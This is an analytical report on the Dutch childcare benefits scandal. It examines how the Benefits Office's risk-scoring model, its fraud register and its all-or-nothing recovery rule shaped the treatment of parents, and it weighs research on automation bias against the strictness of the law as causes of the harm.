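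Childcare reviews cut the yearly benefit by an average of €4,488, or 45%, including files in which the benefit stayed the same or went up. Of the 16,336 reviews that ended in a reduction, 4,742 cut the benefit by more than €10,000. In 5,742 of all childcare reviews, the benefit for the year before or after also changed, though the figures do not show whether the review was the cause.

Parents whose benefit was stopped did not always lose it for the entire year. In 18,832 of the childcare cases, the parent eventually received a final award above zero, decided an average of 530 days after the review. The other 7,222 cases had no such award, but the benefit stopped in 10,181 cases, so at least 2,959 of the stopped cases must have ended with some benefit for that year. In some, the stop may have applied only to the remaining months, and in others the office may have restored the money later.

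By January 2024 the state had recognised 4,451 (about 22%) of the 20,022 people in the childcare reviews as victims of the scandal, some only provisionally. The office may have wronged these parents in another check or year, so the figure does not show that the model's reviews harmed 22% of the people it flagged.

### Were reviewers harsher with the model's cases?

The Benefits Office studied whether a flag from the model led to harsher treatment than other kinds of checks. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, compared 600 childcare files that the model had flagged with 600 that the high-amount check had flagged. It used the same number of files from each year so that rule changes would not distort the comparison. Staff who had never handled the model's cases recorded from the files what the reviewers had done, without judging whether it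 was right. Two outside professors, one of social psychology and one of statistics, checked the design and the results.

| Childcare files in the sample | Flagged by the model | Flagged by the high-amount check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files examined | 600 | 600 |
| Reviewer asked for documents | 448 | 499 |
| Parent's reply missing or incomplete | 221 | 197 |
| Reviewer then sent a reminder | 71 (32%) | 14 (7%) |

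Reviewers were more lenient about reminders in cases the model had flagged. They were also slightly less likely to have to review the same benefit year more than once in these cases, doing so in 53 files compared with 67. The office found no notable differences between the written instructions for the various checks, and concluded that there was no sign that reviewers treated cases more harshly after the model flagged them.

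The office made a similar comparison for rent benefit, but it failed because the comparison files were a poor match. The office had chosen files that a reviewer had marked for manual checks after an earlier review, and reviewers often already had the necessary documents and did nothing further. This also weakens the study's finding, in the model's favour, that reviewers phoned the applicant or a third party, such as a childcare centre or housing association, in 140 of the model's 1,200 files and in 83 of the 1,200 comparison files. Half of those comparison files were these rent cases.

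However, reviewers entered a code for "different treatment" more often after reviewing a case from the model than after reviewing other cases. This code could send an applicant's later changes to manual review, though the office reports that it seldom led to any further action. Reviewers may have used it more often because they remained more suspicious of the model's cases, but the study did not examine their reasons.

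The childcare comparison is reasonable evidence that reviewers did not treat the model's cases differently from those selected by the high-amount check. It cannot show whether they would have been more lenient with unflagged files, because both selections marked files as risky and could have made reviewers equally suspicious. The office could have settled this by including a comparison with random files, but it did not.

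### Why a small gap could cost a whole year's benefit

Reviewers had considerable freedom to decide how much proof to ask for, whether to send a reminder and whether to call. Once they found a gap in the proof, they had very little freedom because recovery was all-or-nothing.

No law explicitly said that a parent should lose the whole benefit over a small defect. The Tweede Kamer traces this rule to two laws that lacked clear rules on partial compliance. The Childcare Act set the conditions for the benefit, and the 2005 benefits law governed payment and recovery. The Benefits Office had to decide for itself how to treat a parent who had met the conditions for most of the childcare but not all of it. It first decided that even a small defect, such as a missing signature or a wrong date of birth, removed the parent's right to any benefit, so it set the benefit at zero. It then read article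 26 of the 2005 law as a duty to reclaim the full difference between that amount and what it had paid. The Council of State approved this interpretation for years.

The pressure to apply the rule came partly from outside the office. On 28 May 2013, a month after the model went into use, the head of the tax administration, Peter Veld, brought up the consequences for parents with officials from the Ministry of Social Affairs. Maarten Camps, a director-general there, held that the recoveries had to begin anyway, and the office started them in June. Frans Weekers, then state secretary for finance, told the inquiry that without a hardship clause he would have needed the consent of Social Affairs to depart from the rule.

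Suppose the parent with the extra day of childcare has costs of €13,200 for the year and a benefit of €12,000. Her own share is €1,200, but she pays only €1,000. Under the strict reading, she has not met the condition, so the office reclaims the full €12,000.

Under a proportionate reading, the office would let her keep the share of the benefit that matches the costs she did cover. The €12,000 benefit pays for about 90.9% of her €13,200 childcare costs. Subtracting the €200 gap leaves costs of €13,000, and 90.9% of that is about €11,818. The office would reclaim the remaining €182.

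The strict reading also took more from poorer parents for the same mistake. A parent with a high income might receive only a third of the same costs and owe the rest herself:

| | Parent on a low income | Parent on a high income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Childcare costs | €13,200 | €13,200 |
| Benefit | €12,000 | €4,400 |
| Own share due | €1,200 | €8,800 |
| Own share paid | €1,000 | €8,600 |
| Office reclaims, strict reading | €12,000 | €4,400 |
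| Office reclaims, proportionate reading | €182 | €67 |

Both parents are €200 short, and under the strict reading both must repay 66 times as much as under the proportionate one. But the low-income parent must repay €7,600 more than the high-income parent, and most of the parents the model selected for review had low incomes.

The office intended its checks before payment to spare parents large debts, since an early correction stops an overpayment from growing. The State Secretary for Finance acknowledged that under the strict rules the checks often created such debts instead. According to the State Secretary, reviewers applied the strict, all-or-nothing reading of the rules through October 2019, when the Council of State abandoned it. The office stopped using the model a month later, so nearly every childcare file the model sent to a reviewer came under that reading.

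### Corrections, recoveries and fines

After a review, the office could lower the benefit to the amount it thought was due (a correction), demand back money it had already paid out (a recovery), or impose a fine as an additional punishment. Accounts of the scandal often use "penalty" for anything that cost a parent money.

A correction and a recovery can differ widely in size. Suppose the office pays the parent's €12,000 in monthly advances of €1,000 and discovers the €200 gap after five payments. Under the strict reading, the correction is €12,000. The recovery is only €5,000, because that is all she has received, and the office never pays her the other €7,000. If the office discovers the gap after the last payment, the correction and the recovery are both €12,000.

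The average cut of €4,488 after a childcare review was therefore a correction rather than a fine. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* calls the 45% an average recovery, but the underlying data compare the yearly benefit before and after the review, including money that the office had not yet paid, so it is not clear from those figures how much parents had to pay back. When parents did have to repay money, the case went to the office's collection staff, who first offered a standard repayment plan to anyone who could not pay at once. Whether a parent could get a personal plan depended partly on the intent or gross negligence label, which was also not a fine.

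Fines were rare. The *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* records fines after 136 of the 26,054 childcare reviews (about 0.5%) and 34 of the rent reviews. Only these fines were penalties in the legal sense. But a recovery of €12,000 over a gap of €200 was in effect a punishment, because it took back far more than the parent had received in error.

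Dutch administrative law normally requires an authority to match a fine to the seriousness of the offence and the person's degree of blame. The office read the benefits law as requiring no such test when it recovered benefits. On that reading, it had to consider whether a parent was at fault before fining her a few hundred euros, but not before reclaiming a year's benefit.

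## How did a score or a suspicion follow a parent through the agency?

Officials at the Benefits Office passed suspicions to one another well before they had a risk score. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry found that in 2009 they kept a spreadsheet of people whose payments they had blocked. Some people were on it because of fraud or suspected fraud, others because a document had not yet arrived. Staff had not kept the list up to date, so a parent who had since sent the document could still be receiving nothing. From 2013, a suspicion could also reach other officials as a risk score, a link to a suspect childcare agency, an entry in the fraud register or a label on a debt.

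### The score outside the monthly run

On 8 December 2021, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën told parliament that the office had not used the model in its CAF investigations of organised fraud. In the correction of 21 April 2022, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën wrote that the screening team could pass the scores in its assessments to CAF investigators, the fraud teams and the IST teams. In June 2022, de Vries (2022) told a member of parliament in *Beantwoording van Kamervragen Azarkan (DENK) over het Risicoclassificatiemodel van Toeslagen* that the previous state secretary had not known about this. It came out because media questions led the office to look again.

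The fullest account of who received the scores is *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), which the Benefits Office commissioned from the consulting firm PwC. PwC studied more than 2,300 documents and interviewed 56 officials but did not search individual mailboxes. The office's data analysts had usually given scores to colleagues who asked, without keeping a record, and had refused requests from outside the office. PwC could not establish how widely the scores had spread, so its counts are best read as minimums.

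The screening team started work in 2016. When a tip came in about a childcare agency or another suspected organiser, the team prepared a short assessment called a quickscan. It listed how many parents were involved, where they lived, how much money was at stake and, often, the parents' risk scores. Every two weeks, representatives of the enforcement, IST and fraud teams met to decide whether to investigate.

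PwC found scores in 41 of the 79 quickscans it received, covering more than 9,000 people. In three of these quickscans, the high scores of 139 people helped persuade officials to open a case. In two other cases, officials named the scores as the reason for requesting an investigation. One of these investigations went ahead, and officials examined 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them.

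Investigators in two further cases used scores to choose whom to examine among 2,220 people. Someone had to meet at least two of six criteria:

- a high risk score
- an entry in the fraud register
- an unusual rent
- an unusual stated income
- a suspicious IP address
- involvement in an earlier fraud case

The investigators selected 130 people in this way. Requiring two criteria was a weak safeguard because the criteria were not independent. A person from an earlier fraud case might be in the register because of that same case, so one suspicion could satisfy two criteria.

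According to the official position quoted in the Tweede Kamer's inquiry, the model did not select CAF cases and only supplied extra information about tips from elsewhere. That seems right for most cases, since PwC documented a role for scores in starting or carrying out at most seven of the 142 for which it had papers. But it does not fit the two requests that gave the scores as the reason.

Officials who received a score had little means of testing it. According to PwC, only a small circle of staff understood what drove the scores. A high score also supported a tip less than it appeared to, because the model tended to give high scores to single parents on low incomes. A childcare agency that served many such families would have looked risky even if all their claims were correct. De Vries reported that staff kept using the scores from the model's last run, in late 2019, until July 2020.

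PwC found that ordinary reviewers knew the files they received from the model had high scores, a point the ministry's earlier accounts had left open. Several officials told PwC that reviewers asked for documents as their instructions required, and may have searched them extra carefully to confirm the high score. This is direct, if second-hand, evidence that a flag could influence a reviewer who never saw the numerical score. Reviewers first judged for themselves whether a claim looked risky, and could approve it without investigating. PwC found neither a letter asking for documents nor a correction in 5,404 of the 26,054 childcare cases, so reviewers may have approved up to that many without investigating.

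### Joint inspections

The Benefits Office also used risk scores to help choose which addresses to put forward for joint inspections. In the National Steering Group for Intervention Teams, municipalities, the tax administration and other agencies work together to find benefit and tax fraud, usually in one neighbourhood at a time. From mid-2017 the Benefits Office plotted risk scores on a map of a proposed area and joined the project only if enough addresses had high scores. If it took part, its staff could nominate an address because of a high score or because they doubted that the claimant lived there.

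In ten projects the office nominated 561 addresses. Scores contributed to 107 of these nominations and were the only reason for 56. At least one other agency had to nominate the same address before the agencies discussed it and decided whether to investigate, for example with a home visit.

Only the tax officials who represented the Benefits Office at these meetings had the scores. When the office nominated an address because of a high score, it gave the other agencies the reason "risk childcare benefit" or "risk rent benefit". A municipal official could easily have mistaken this for a finding about the household, and it included nothing they could check. The requirement that another agency also nominate the address was a better safeguard, provided that agency had its own reason.

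The results do not suggest that the scores were a worse guide than the office's other reasons. Benefits later changed at 11 of the 107 addresses (10%) and at 31 of the other 454 (7%). But the office does not know how many addresses the agencies inspected in either group, and some of the changes may have had other causes.

The Tweede Kamer's inquiry committee writes in its summary of the model that the office shared the data of people with high scores with outside partners, but in the full chapter it accepts PwC's finding that the scores did not go directly to those partners. The committee also found a memo from January 2018 about an agreement to add two indicators, based on the office's scores, to SyRI, a government system that linked databases to look for fraud. PwC found no regular sharing of scores with SyRI, so the plan may never have been carried out. The office also used the scores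 once in its own investigation into possible terrorism financing.

### Suspected because of the childcare agency

Many parents came under suspicion through a "facilitator", a person or organisation that officials suspected of organising fraud. Tips came from within the tax administration, from municipalities and from the municipal health services, which inspect childcare. The national CAF team (*Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*) could investigate the childcare agency, but the Benefits Office's own IST and fraud teams dealt with the parents. Because the office filed all its investigations of organised misuse under the name "CAF", it is easy to attribute to the CAF team decisions it did not make.

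To identify parents, staff searched a database for people connected with the agency. The office could then decide to check all of those people's claims by hand. A parent could therefore come under suspicion even if no figure in her own application was doubtful.

The best-known case, CAF 11, began in October 2013 with suspicions about a childminding agency in Eindhoven. On 1 September 2014, the managers of the Benefits Office decided to stop the benefits of the agency's customers and asked the parents to bring in proof that they were entitled to them. In a 2017 report on 232 families in the case, the National Ombudsman concluded that the office had been disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation.

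The tax office stopped current payments before seeing the parents' evidence, which it did not do in an ordinary review. Officials could still check whether each family had a valid contract and had paid its share of the costs. But the original suspicion was about the childcare agency, and parents' bank statements could not clear the agency.

Dulce Goncalves-Tavares, whom the tax office had ordered to repay €200,000, told the inquiry that as soon as she gave her citizen number on the phone, officials knew there was to be "no mercy". She later read in her file what staff and the fraud team had written to each other about her and the other parents at the same childcare centre. As she recalled it, the message was to punish the parents and set everything to zero. This is one parent's memory of her file, but it describes how a judgement about a group could reach the official who answered the phone.

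In its 2020 report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that government auditors had found staff requesting applicants' nationality, including any second nationality, for CAF cases. The authority concluded that the office had not needed this information to look for organised fraud. Until October 2018, lacking Dutch nationality also helped to raise a parent's childcare risk score, so nationality could count against her twice if investigators had the scores.

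### The fraud register and the watchlist

The tax administration began using the fraud register in November 2013 and copied in the records of about 100,000 people from an older system. By the end of 2019 the Benefits Office had registered another 9,084 people. An employee at a fraud desk chose by hand which tips about benefits to register. A reviewer who suspected a deliberate error could also send the case to the fraud team, which sometimes registered the parent.

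The tax administration's own 2019 privacy assessment, cited in the Tweede Kamer's inquiry, found that officials had registered people on unreliable suspicions, such as a report from concerned neighbours, without assessing the facts. They did not routinely verify or update the reports. As a result, the register mixed confirmed fraudsters with people nobody had investigated and people an investigation had cleared. It also contained ordinary requests from the public, because the Benefits Office used it to manage its workload until 2017.

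About 4,500 tax officials had access to the register until a clean-up in May 2019 reduced the number to about 1,000. Counter staff could see only whether a person was in the register. Others could read the notes in the entry, but these often did not make clear what a report meant or how serious it was. Parents could not correct mistakes because the tax administration did not tell people that they were in the register, even when they asked to see their data.

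About half of the people the Benefits Office registered, roughly 4,500, ended up on its watchlist. A member of the fraud team added each name by hand, and the office then asked those people for proof with every application or change. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën could not say why some registered people were on the list and others were not. If the ministry could not work out the reason afterwards, a reviewer with one of these files probably could not at the time.

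Reviewers could check the new application on its merits, and a correct one should have passed. But repeated reviews were risky even for parents who did everything right, because the office sometimes lost documents. If such errors affected one review in twenty, a parent reviewed once would have a 5% chance of losing money. A parent who reported four changes a year and stayed on the list for three years would go through twelve reviews, with a 46% chance of at least one error. Under all-or-nothing recovery, a single error could cost her a whole year's benefit.

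The office also had an exclusion list, which delayed the final decision on a person's benefit. An earlier PwC study, which the Tweede Kamer's inquiry cites, found that at least 400 people had waited more than a year for a final decision because of their registration. It also found that the office sometimes stopped people's benefits when it registered them, without investigating. According to the inquiry, some benefits that the office stopped later turned out to be lawful.

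In those cases, officials treated an entry in the register as if it were the result of an investigation. This is clearer evidence of deference than anything in the records of the model's monthly reviews, although the officials were usually deferring to a report from another person. The register was not automatically connected to the model, according to de Vries. People passed on suspicions from one to the other, for example when a reviewer referred a flagged case to the fraud team.

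### The intent or gross negligence label

The standard repayment plan ran for 24 months. For the parent in the earlier example, who had to repay €12,000 because of a €200 gap, that meant €500 a month. If she could not afford it and asked for a personal plan based on what she could pay, officials judged whether she had caused the debt through intent or gross negligence.

If they decided that she had, they turned her down. In some cases the tax administration also refused to take part in a voluntary debt settlement, an out-of-court arrangement between a debtor and her creditors. It could then collect the money by force, which could leave parents with less than the minimum needed to live on.

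In the letter of 8 December 2021, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën admitted that officials had often applied the label without enough evidence, or too readily when the debt exceeded "a certain amount". The letter doesn't state that amount or how many labels proved unfounded. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry mentions €10,000, but for a different step. People with a tax or benefit debt of that size were refused a personal plan or debt settlement, without any further look at their case, if they had the label, a fraud report in the register or both.

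The size of the debt was poor evidence of intent because it depended largely on all-or-nothing recovery. If an official inferred bad faith from the €12,000 debt instead of looking at the €200 gap, the office's own strict reading of the law made the parent look dishonest. Parents on low incomes were especially exposed to this because they received larger benefits.

The register and the label could also appear to confirm each other. Officials consulted the register when considering requests for a personal plan. From 2017, the fraud team decided whether the label applied to a parent, and it sometimes added parents to the register after deciding that it did. An untested tip could therefore count against someone who asked for a personal plan, and a label based on little more than a large debt could lead to a new entry in the register. An official who later saw both might reasonably think two colleagues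 had independently reached the same conclusion.

The debt collection staff were in a poor position to notice any of this. PwC reports that the collection procedures took no account of why the office had reduced a benefit or selected the parent for a check. From 2017, the staff relied on the fraud team's judgement when they decided on a personal plan.

PwC also counted how many of the applications flagged by the model had a link to a register entry or a label.

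| Applications flagged by the model, 2014–2019 | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All flagged applications | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Followed by an entry in the fraud register | 1,208 (4.6%) | 515 (0.8%) |
| Followed by an intent or gross negligence label | 2,751 (10.6%) | 599 (0.9%) |

PwC's summary gives only the combined rates, 2% for the register and 4% for the label, so it does not show how much more often both followed a childcare case. Larger debts may explain much of the difference in labels, because officials applied the label too readily to large amounts. PwC could not tell whether a label belonged to the debt from the flagged application or to another one, so the figures do not show that the model's flag led to the label. Testing whether a flag made the label more likely would require the rate of labelling among parents with similar debts whom the model had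 not flagged, which PwC did not calculate.

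## Were officials deferring to the algorithm or applying a harsh law?

Many writers treat the childcare benefits scandal as a warning about officials who trust a computer too much. Others think the law would have ruined the same kinds of families even if a clerk had chosen the files by hand. Which explanation is right affects the remedy, because a government that blames its software can ban it and leave the repayment rule unchanged.

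An official who cut a flagged parent's benefit could have been doing any of four things, and each would have left different evidence in the records.

| Explanation | What the official was doing | What the records should show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | Trusting the flag or score over the evidence in the file | Few flagged parents cleared, and harsher treatment of the model's cases than of others |
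| Selective adherence | Trusting the flag more when the parent fitted a stereotype | Parents of foreign origin losing benefit more often than Dutch parents with the same papers |
| Presumption of guilt | Treating any suspect as a fraudster until the parent proved otherwise | Equally harsh treatment after a tip or a link to a suspect childcare agency |
| Strict law and instructions | Applying a rule that the official could not soften | Huge repayments for small gaps, however the case arose, both before and after 2013 |

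Both explanations can apply to the same file. A flag might make a reviewer suspicious enough to ask for a year of receipts, and the instructions might then require the reviewer to reclaim everything because one is missing.

### Did reviewers take the flag as proof?

Ordinary reviewers did not see the risk score, but they knew that the files the model selected had scored high, so they could have deferred to that. They left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 37% of the childcare reviews, whereas they would have cleared almost nobody if they had taken the flag as proof of an error.

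A milder bias could still have affected the other 63%. Suppose 50 of every 100 flagged claims were correct, and reviewers never cleared a claim that was wrong. Since they cleared 37, they must have cut 13 correct claims, or about one in four. If only 40 were correct, they cut 3 of them, or about one in thirteen. The Benefits Office could have rechecked old files to find out how many correct claims were cut, but its 2024 study did not judge whether reviewers had been right.

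The study is more useful for judging whether reviewers gave the model special authority. They were more lenient about reminders in the model's cases than in those from the high-amount check, which was just a limit in euros. If they had been especially deferential to self-learning software, they should have been harsher with the model's cases.

The evidence of deference is better for officials who received the scores themselves. They sometimes acted on high ones that few of them could have explained, though PwC documented this in only a handful of CAF investigations.

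### Parents who came under suspicion in other ways

Parents whose childcare agency was under investigation received some of the harshest treatment. In the CAF 11 case in 2014, the office stopped current payments before it had seen the parents' evidence, which it did not do in an ordinary review. The screening team only began adding risk scores to such cases two years later, so scores probably played no part. These parents fared worse than the parents the model flagged, but they should have fared better if deference to the model had been the main cause of the harm.

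This fits a presumption of guilt, and so does the way officials applied the label of intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, relying on the 2020 inquiry, officials gave the label by default, without further checks, to parents they had already marked as fraudsters if those parents had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. They used the €3,000 limit to process thousands of requests for repayment plans faster.

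A lecture on the website of the Nationaal Archief, the Dutch national archives, gives a similar account. A missing document could be enough for the label, and no second official had to agree. Staff then turned away labelled parents who phoned or came to the counter, on the grounds that fraudsters should be told no more than necessary. Parents who had only mislaid a receipt therefore could not find out which one was missing.

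The €3,000 limit also makes it hard to tell whether officials presumed parents guilty or were just obeying a rule. An official could apply the limit without suspecting the parent, because somebody had already built the suspicion into the procedure, so training that official to be more open-minded would have changed little.

The office also had a financial reason to keep looking for fraud. Amnesty International reports that the tax administration had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods, including the model. The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry found that the expected proceeds led agencies to look for extra fraud cases even where there were none. An office under that pressure has little reason to give parents the benefit of the doubt, whether the suspicion came from software, a neighbour or a colleague.

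### Harm before April 2013

Parents faced ruinous demands before the model existed. *The exhibition texts in English*, from the Dutch tax and customs museum (Belasting & Douane Museum), dates the first large recoveries to 2008, when the office settled earlier years and found that half of all applicants had received too much. Most of the large recoveries were for childcare benefit, and the tax administration had already adopted its hard line on parents who met only some of the conditions. In 2011 the Council of State began to apply the all-or-nothing reading of the law in childcare cases.

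The Tweede Kamer's inquiry found internal documents that show what some officials thought at the time. In June 2009 a member of the office's management wrote that people did not report changes on time because the rules were complicated and people did not know them or the consequences. In August a "crash team" on childcare fraud told the managers that it saw little reason to suspect structural fraud, though it saw many individual cases and flaws in the office's own work. The team described unrest among staff who sensed that something was wrong with a case but were not allowed to depart from the work instructions. It advised the managers to give staff somewhere to take their questions.

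The August memo came from a team that was looking for fraud, so it may describe cases in which staff suspected fraud but had to keep paying. It could also describe staff who pitied parents but had to punish them. Either way, staff had to follow the work instructions over their own judgement, four years before the model was introduced.

DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020), an article about a Socialist member of parliament who campaigned for the parents, gives clearer evidence of sympathy among officials. It reports that rank-and-file civil servants knew how badly the fraud strategy was hurting parents and warned about it. Automation bias does not explain their conduct well, because it keeps people from noticing or considering evidence that the machine is wrong, and these officials had noticed the harm.

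Harm occurred before the model launched in 2013, so the model was not necessary for it, but it could still have made the harm worse. It is hard to tell from the timing how much worse, because the CAF team also started in 2013 and heavier penalties took effect in January 2014. Any increase in harm after the launch therefore has several possible causes. The effect of dropping the model is also hard to isolate, because the office gave up its strict reading of the law in October 2019 and the model a month later.

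### Did officials believe some parents less than others?

A test for selective adherence would compare parents with the same paperwork but different origins. Neither the ministry nor the 2024 inquiry made that comparison. Reviewers could look up an applicant's nationality, but nobody has shown that it changed their decisions on flagged claims.

The evidence of prejudice is much stronger for officials who chose whom to investigate. Amnesty International describes a case in which a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Civil servants also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Staff made these selections without a risk score, by querying a database or picking out applicants by hand.

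Similar beliefs may have influenced the model. Paul Veringmeier, who led the enforcement team, told the Tweede Kamer's inquiry that colleagues with years of experience in checking claims, customer service and policy had drawn up the indicators. A reviewer who found a high-scoring parent suspicious may therefore have been recognising the office's idea of a risky parent. The flag and the reviewer's impression would then seem like two separate reasons for doubt, although both came from the same belief.

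### Three experiments about a fictional school

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three online survey experiments in the Netherlands that kept the evidence the same and changed only the source of the advice or the name of the person being assessed. Participants played members of a high school's board who had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. The first two surveys used ordinary citizens, who could plausibly play this role because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards.

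For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, but the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation, so participants who dismissed her were following the score over the written evaluations.

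In the second and third surveys, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The results for the names cover only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second survey and 1,203 in the third.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
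| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Odds ratio, algorithm against consultants (95% interval) | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |
| Followed the score, Dutch name | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed the score, Moroccan name | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |
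| Odds ratio, Moroccan against Dutch name (95% interval) | – | 1.50 (0.95–2.40) | 0.57 (0.35–0.91) |

In the third study, 4.8% of the algorithm group followed the score, so the odds of following it were about 0.050 (4.8 divided by 95.2). The odds in the consultant group were about 0.094 (8.6 divided by 91.4). Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.54, where 1 would mean no difference.

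None of the surveys found automation bias. Most participants in every group followed the written evaluation, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. The two citizen samples together had 1,509 people, enough to detect an increase of roughly five percentage points in most cases, so they could have missed a smaller bias.

The finding of selective adherence among citizens is weaker than the study's summary suggests. It passes the usual 5% threshold with a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not with a two-sided test (p = 0.083). The one-sided test is legitimate because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc registered the direction in advance.

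Most of the difference also came from participants who thought the advice was human. In that group, 12.9% followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 6.2% against the one with the Dutch name. Among those who thought the advice came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, and the study found no sign that an algorithm made the prejudice worse. Still, a one-point difference is weak evidence that people follow an algorithm selectively.

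The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had the Moroccan name. They took the survey between 2 and 22 February 2021, weeks after the cabinet had resigned over the scandal. When asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, 33% of them named the scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. They also consider that participants may have given the answers they thought they should, particularly as the panel had links to the government.

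The researchers support their view by noting that the 498 civil servants who had not known of governments using algorithms were not significantly less likely than the consultants to follow the algorithm (6.9% against 8.8%). But this group is small and still followed the algorithm less often than the consultants did, so the comparison doesn't show that the scandal was the reason. No civil servants took the survey before the scandal peaked, so the study cannot show how they would have behaved in 2014.

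Working at the Benefits Office was also very different from filling in this survey. Participants saw the contrary evidence in a table next to the score. A reviewer had to get it from the parent, and could defer to the flag just by not asking again. Participants made one decision about invented people, with no queue of files and no manager. They had to dismiss someone, whereas a reviewer could clear every file.

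Experience may also make officials more deferential. Psychologists have found automation bias among pilots and medical staff, who use reliable machines every day, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials could become more deferential as they get used to algorithms. Dutch reviewers had that kind of experience, since most of the childcare files the model sent them ended in a lower benefit. The surveys' main limitation is that they compared an algorithm's advice with a consultant's, when comparing a flagged file with the same file unflagged would be more useful for understanding the scandal.

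### When the score on the screen was wrong

An error in the United States let researchers study officials who received mistaken scores in their normal work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers take calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide whether to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with public services. If the score for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the call "mandatory", and a worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

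For some time the tool miscalculated part of its input, often by reading a zero in place of the correct value. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on the workers' screens. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction in which the workers had a choice.

The workers responded to the tool but did not follow it blindly. They still sent about 45% of calls for investigation, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls that deserved the mandatory label. They investigated 66% of all calls that carried the label on screen, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

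They were best at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls displayed with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When a call should have had the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it no matter how low the displayed score was. Later outcomes also supported their choices, as investigators offered services to more than half of the families in the underestimated group and to 15% of the others.

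For benefit claims, the more relevant mistake is a score that is too high, because it would send an honest parent to a reviewer. The workers handled these mistakes less well. They were more sceptical of overestimated scores only at the very top of the scale, perhaps because overlooking a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. A benefits official under pressure to find fraud might lean the same way.

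De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers caught so many errors because they had heard the call themselves, could look up the records behind the score, and had done the job for years without the tool. Dutch reviewers also had access to records, but they depended on parents for much of the proof and had no second source if the office lost a document. The American study is limited because the errors were not assigned at random, many were small, and the recalculated score is itself only a prediction. It does show that experienced officials can resist a wrong score even when doing so takes extra effort.

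Research on American judges is mixed. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in Maryland who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations tended to discount those that were too high but followed some that were too low. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which made pretrial risk assessments compulsory in 2011. More defendants were released at first, but the effect almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one. This is selective adherence in real decisions, and it has a counterpart in the Dutch case, where a prejudiced official could ignore a favourable score as easily as follow an unfavourable one.

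### Who blames the algorithm and who blames the law

*Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire* (Krott, 2023) puts the use of a discriminatory algorithm at the centre of the scandal and says that it claimed many victims. This view is common, but Amnesty International is more careful. In its 2021 report, it calls the model a small but important part of the scandal and states that it does not trace all the harm to discrimination. In a later briefing on algorithm policy, Amnesty International (2023) wrote that the algorithm had partly led to the scandal.

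Amnesty International's case is about discrimination. It argues that the nationality indicator exposed people without Dutch citizenship to more checks, and that the repayment rules then did the most harm to people on low incomes, many of whom belonged to ethnic minorities. The Dutch government replied that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, arguing that a model that treats all foreigners alike still separates them from Dutch citizens. Amnesty's argument is stronger on this point, but its case does more to explain who was likely to be checked than why a check could cost €12,000.

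The journalist Jesse Frederik mainly blames the law. Castelein's (2021) review of his book *Zo hadden we het niet bedoeld* ("That's Not What We Meant") describes the affair as a tangle of circumstances with unintended consequences, in which many parties had their own interests and responsibilities. Frederik's account fits the timing much better than one based on the algorithm, and it explains how officials without any ill will could ruin a family. It is less convincing on the treatment of the Ghanaian applicants, which no benefits law required.

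The all-or-nothing rule that did the damage was also the office's own reading of two unclear laws. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, one speaker cited the legal scholar Besselink's view that nobody had intended this approach. Presenting the 2024 inquiry's findings, van Nispen (2024) blamed lawmakers for not making clear what article 26 of the benefits law meant. Reviewers still had to apply the rule, but the office's leaders could not fairly claim that the law had left them no choice.

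The ministry's position combines the two causes. In December 2021 the State Secretary for Finance wrote that people whose applications the model rated most likely to contain errors had a greater chance of a large correction, because officials applied the rules too strictly.

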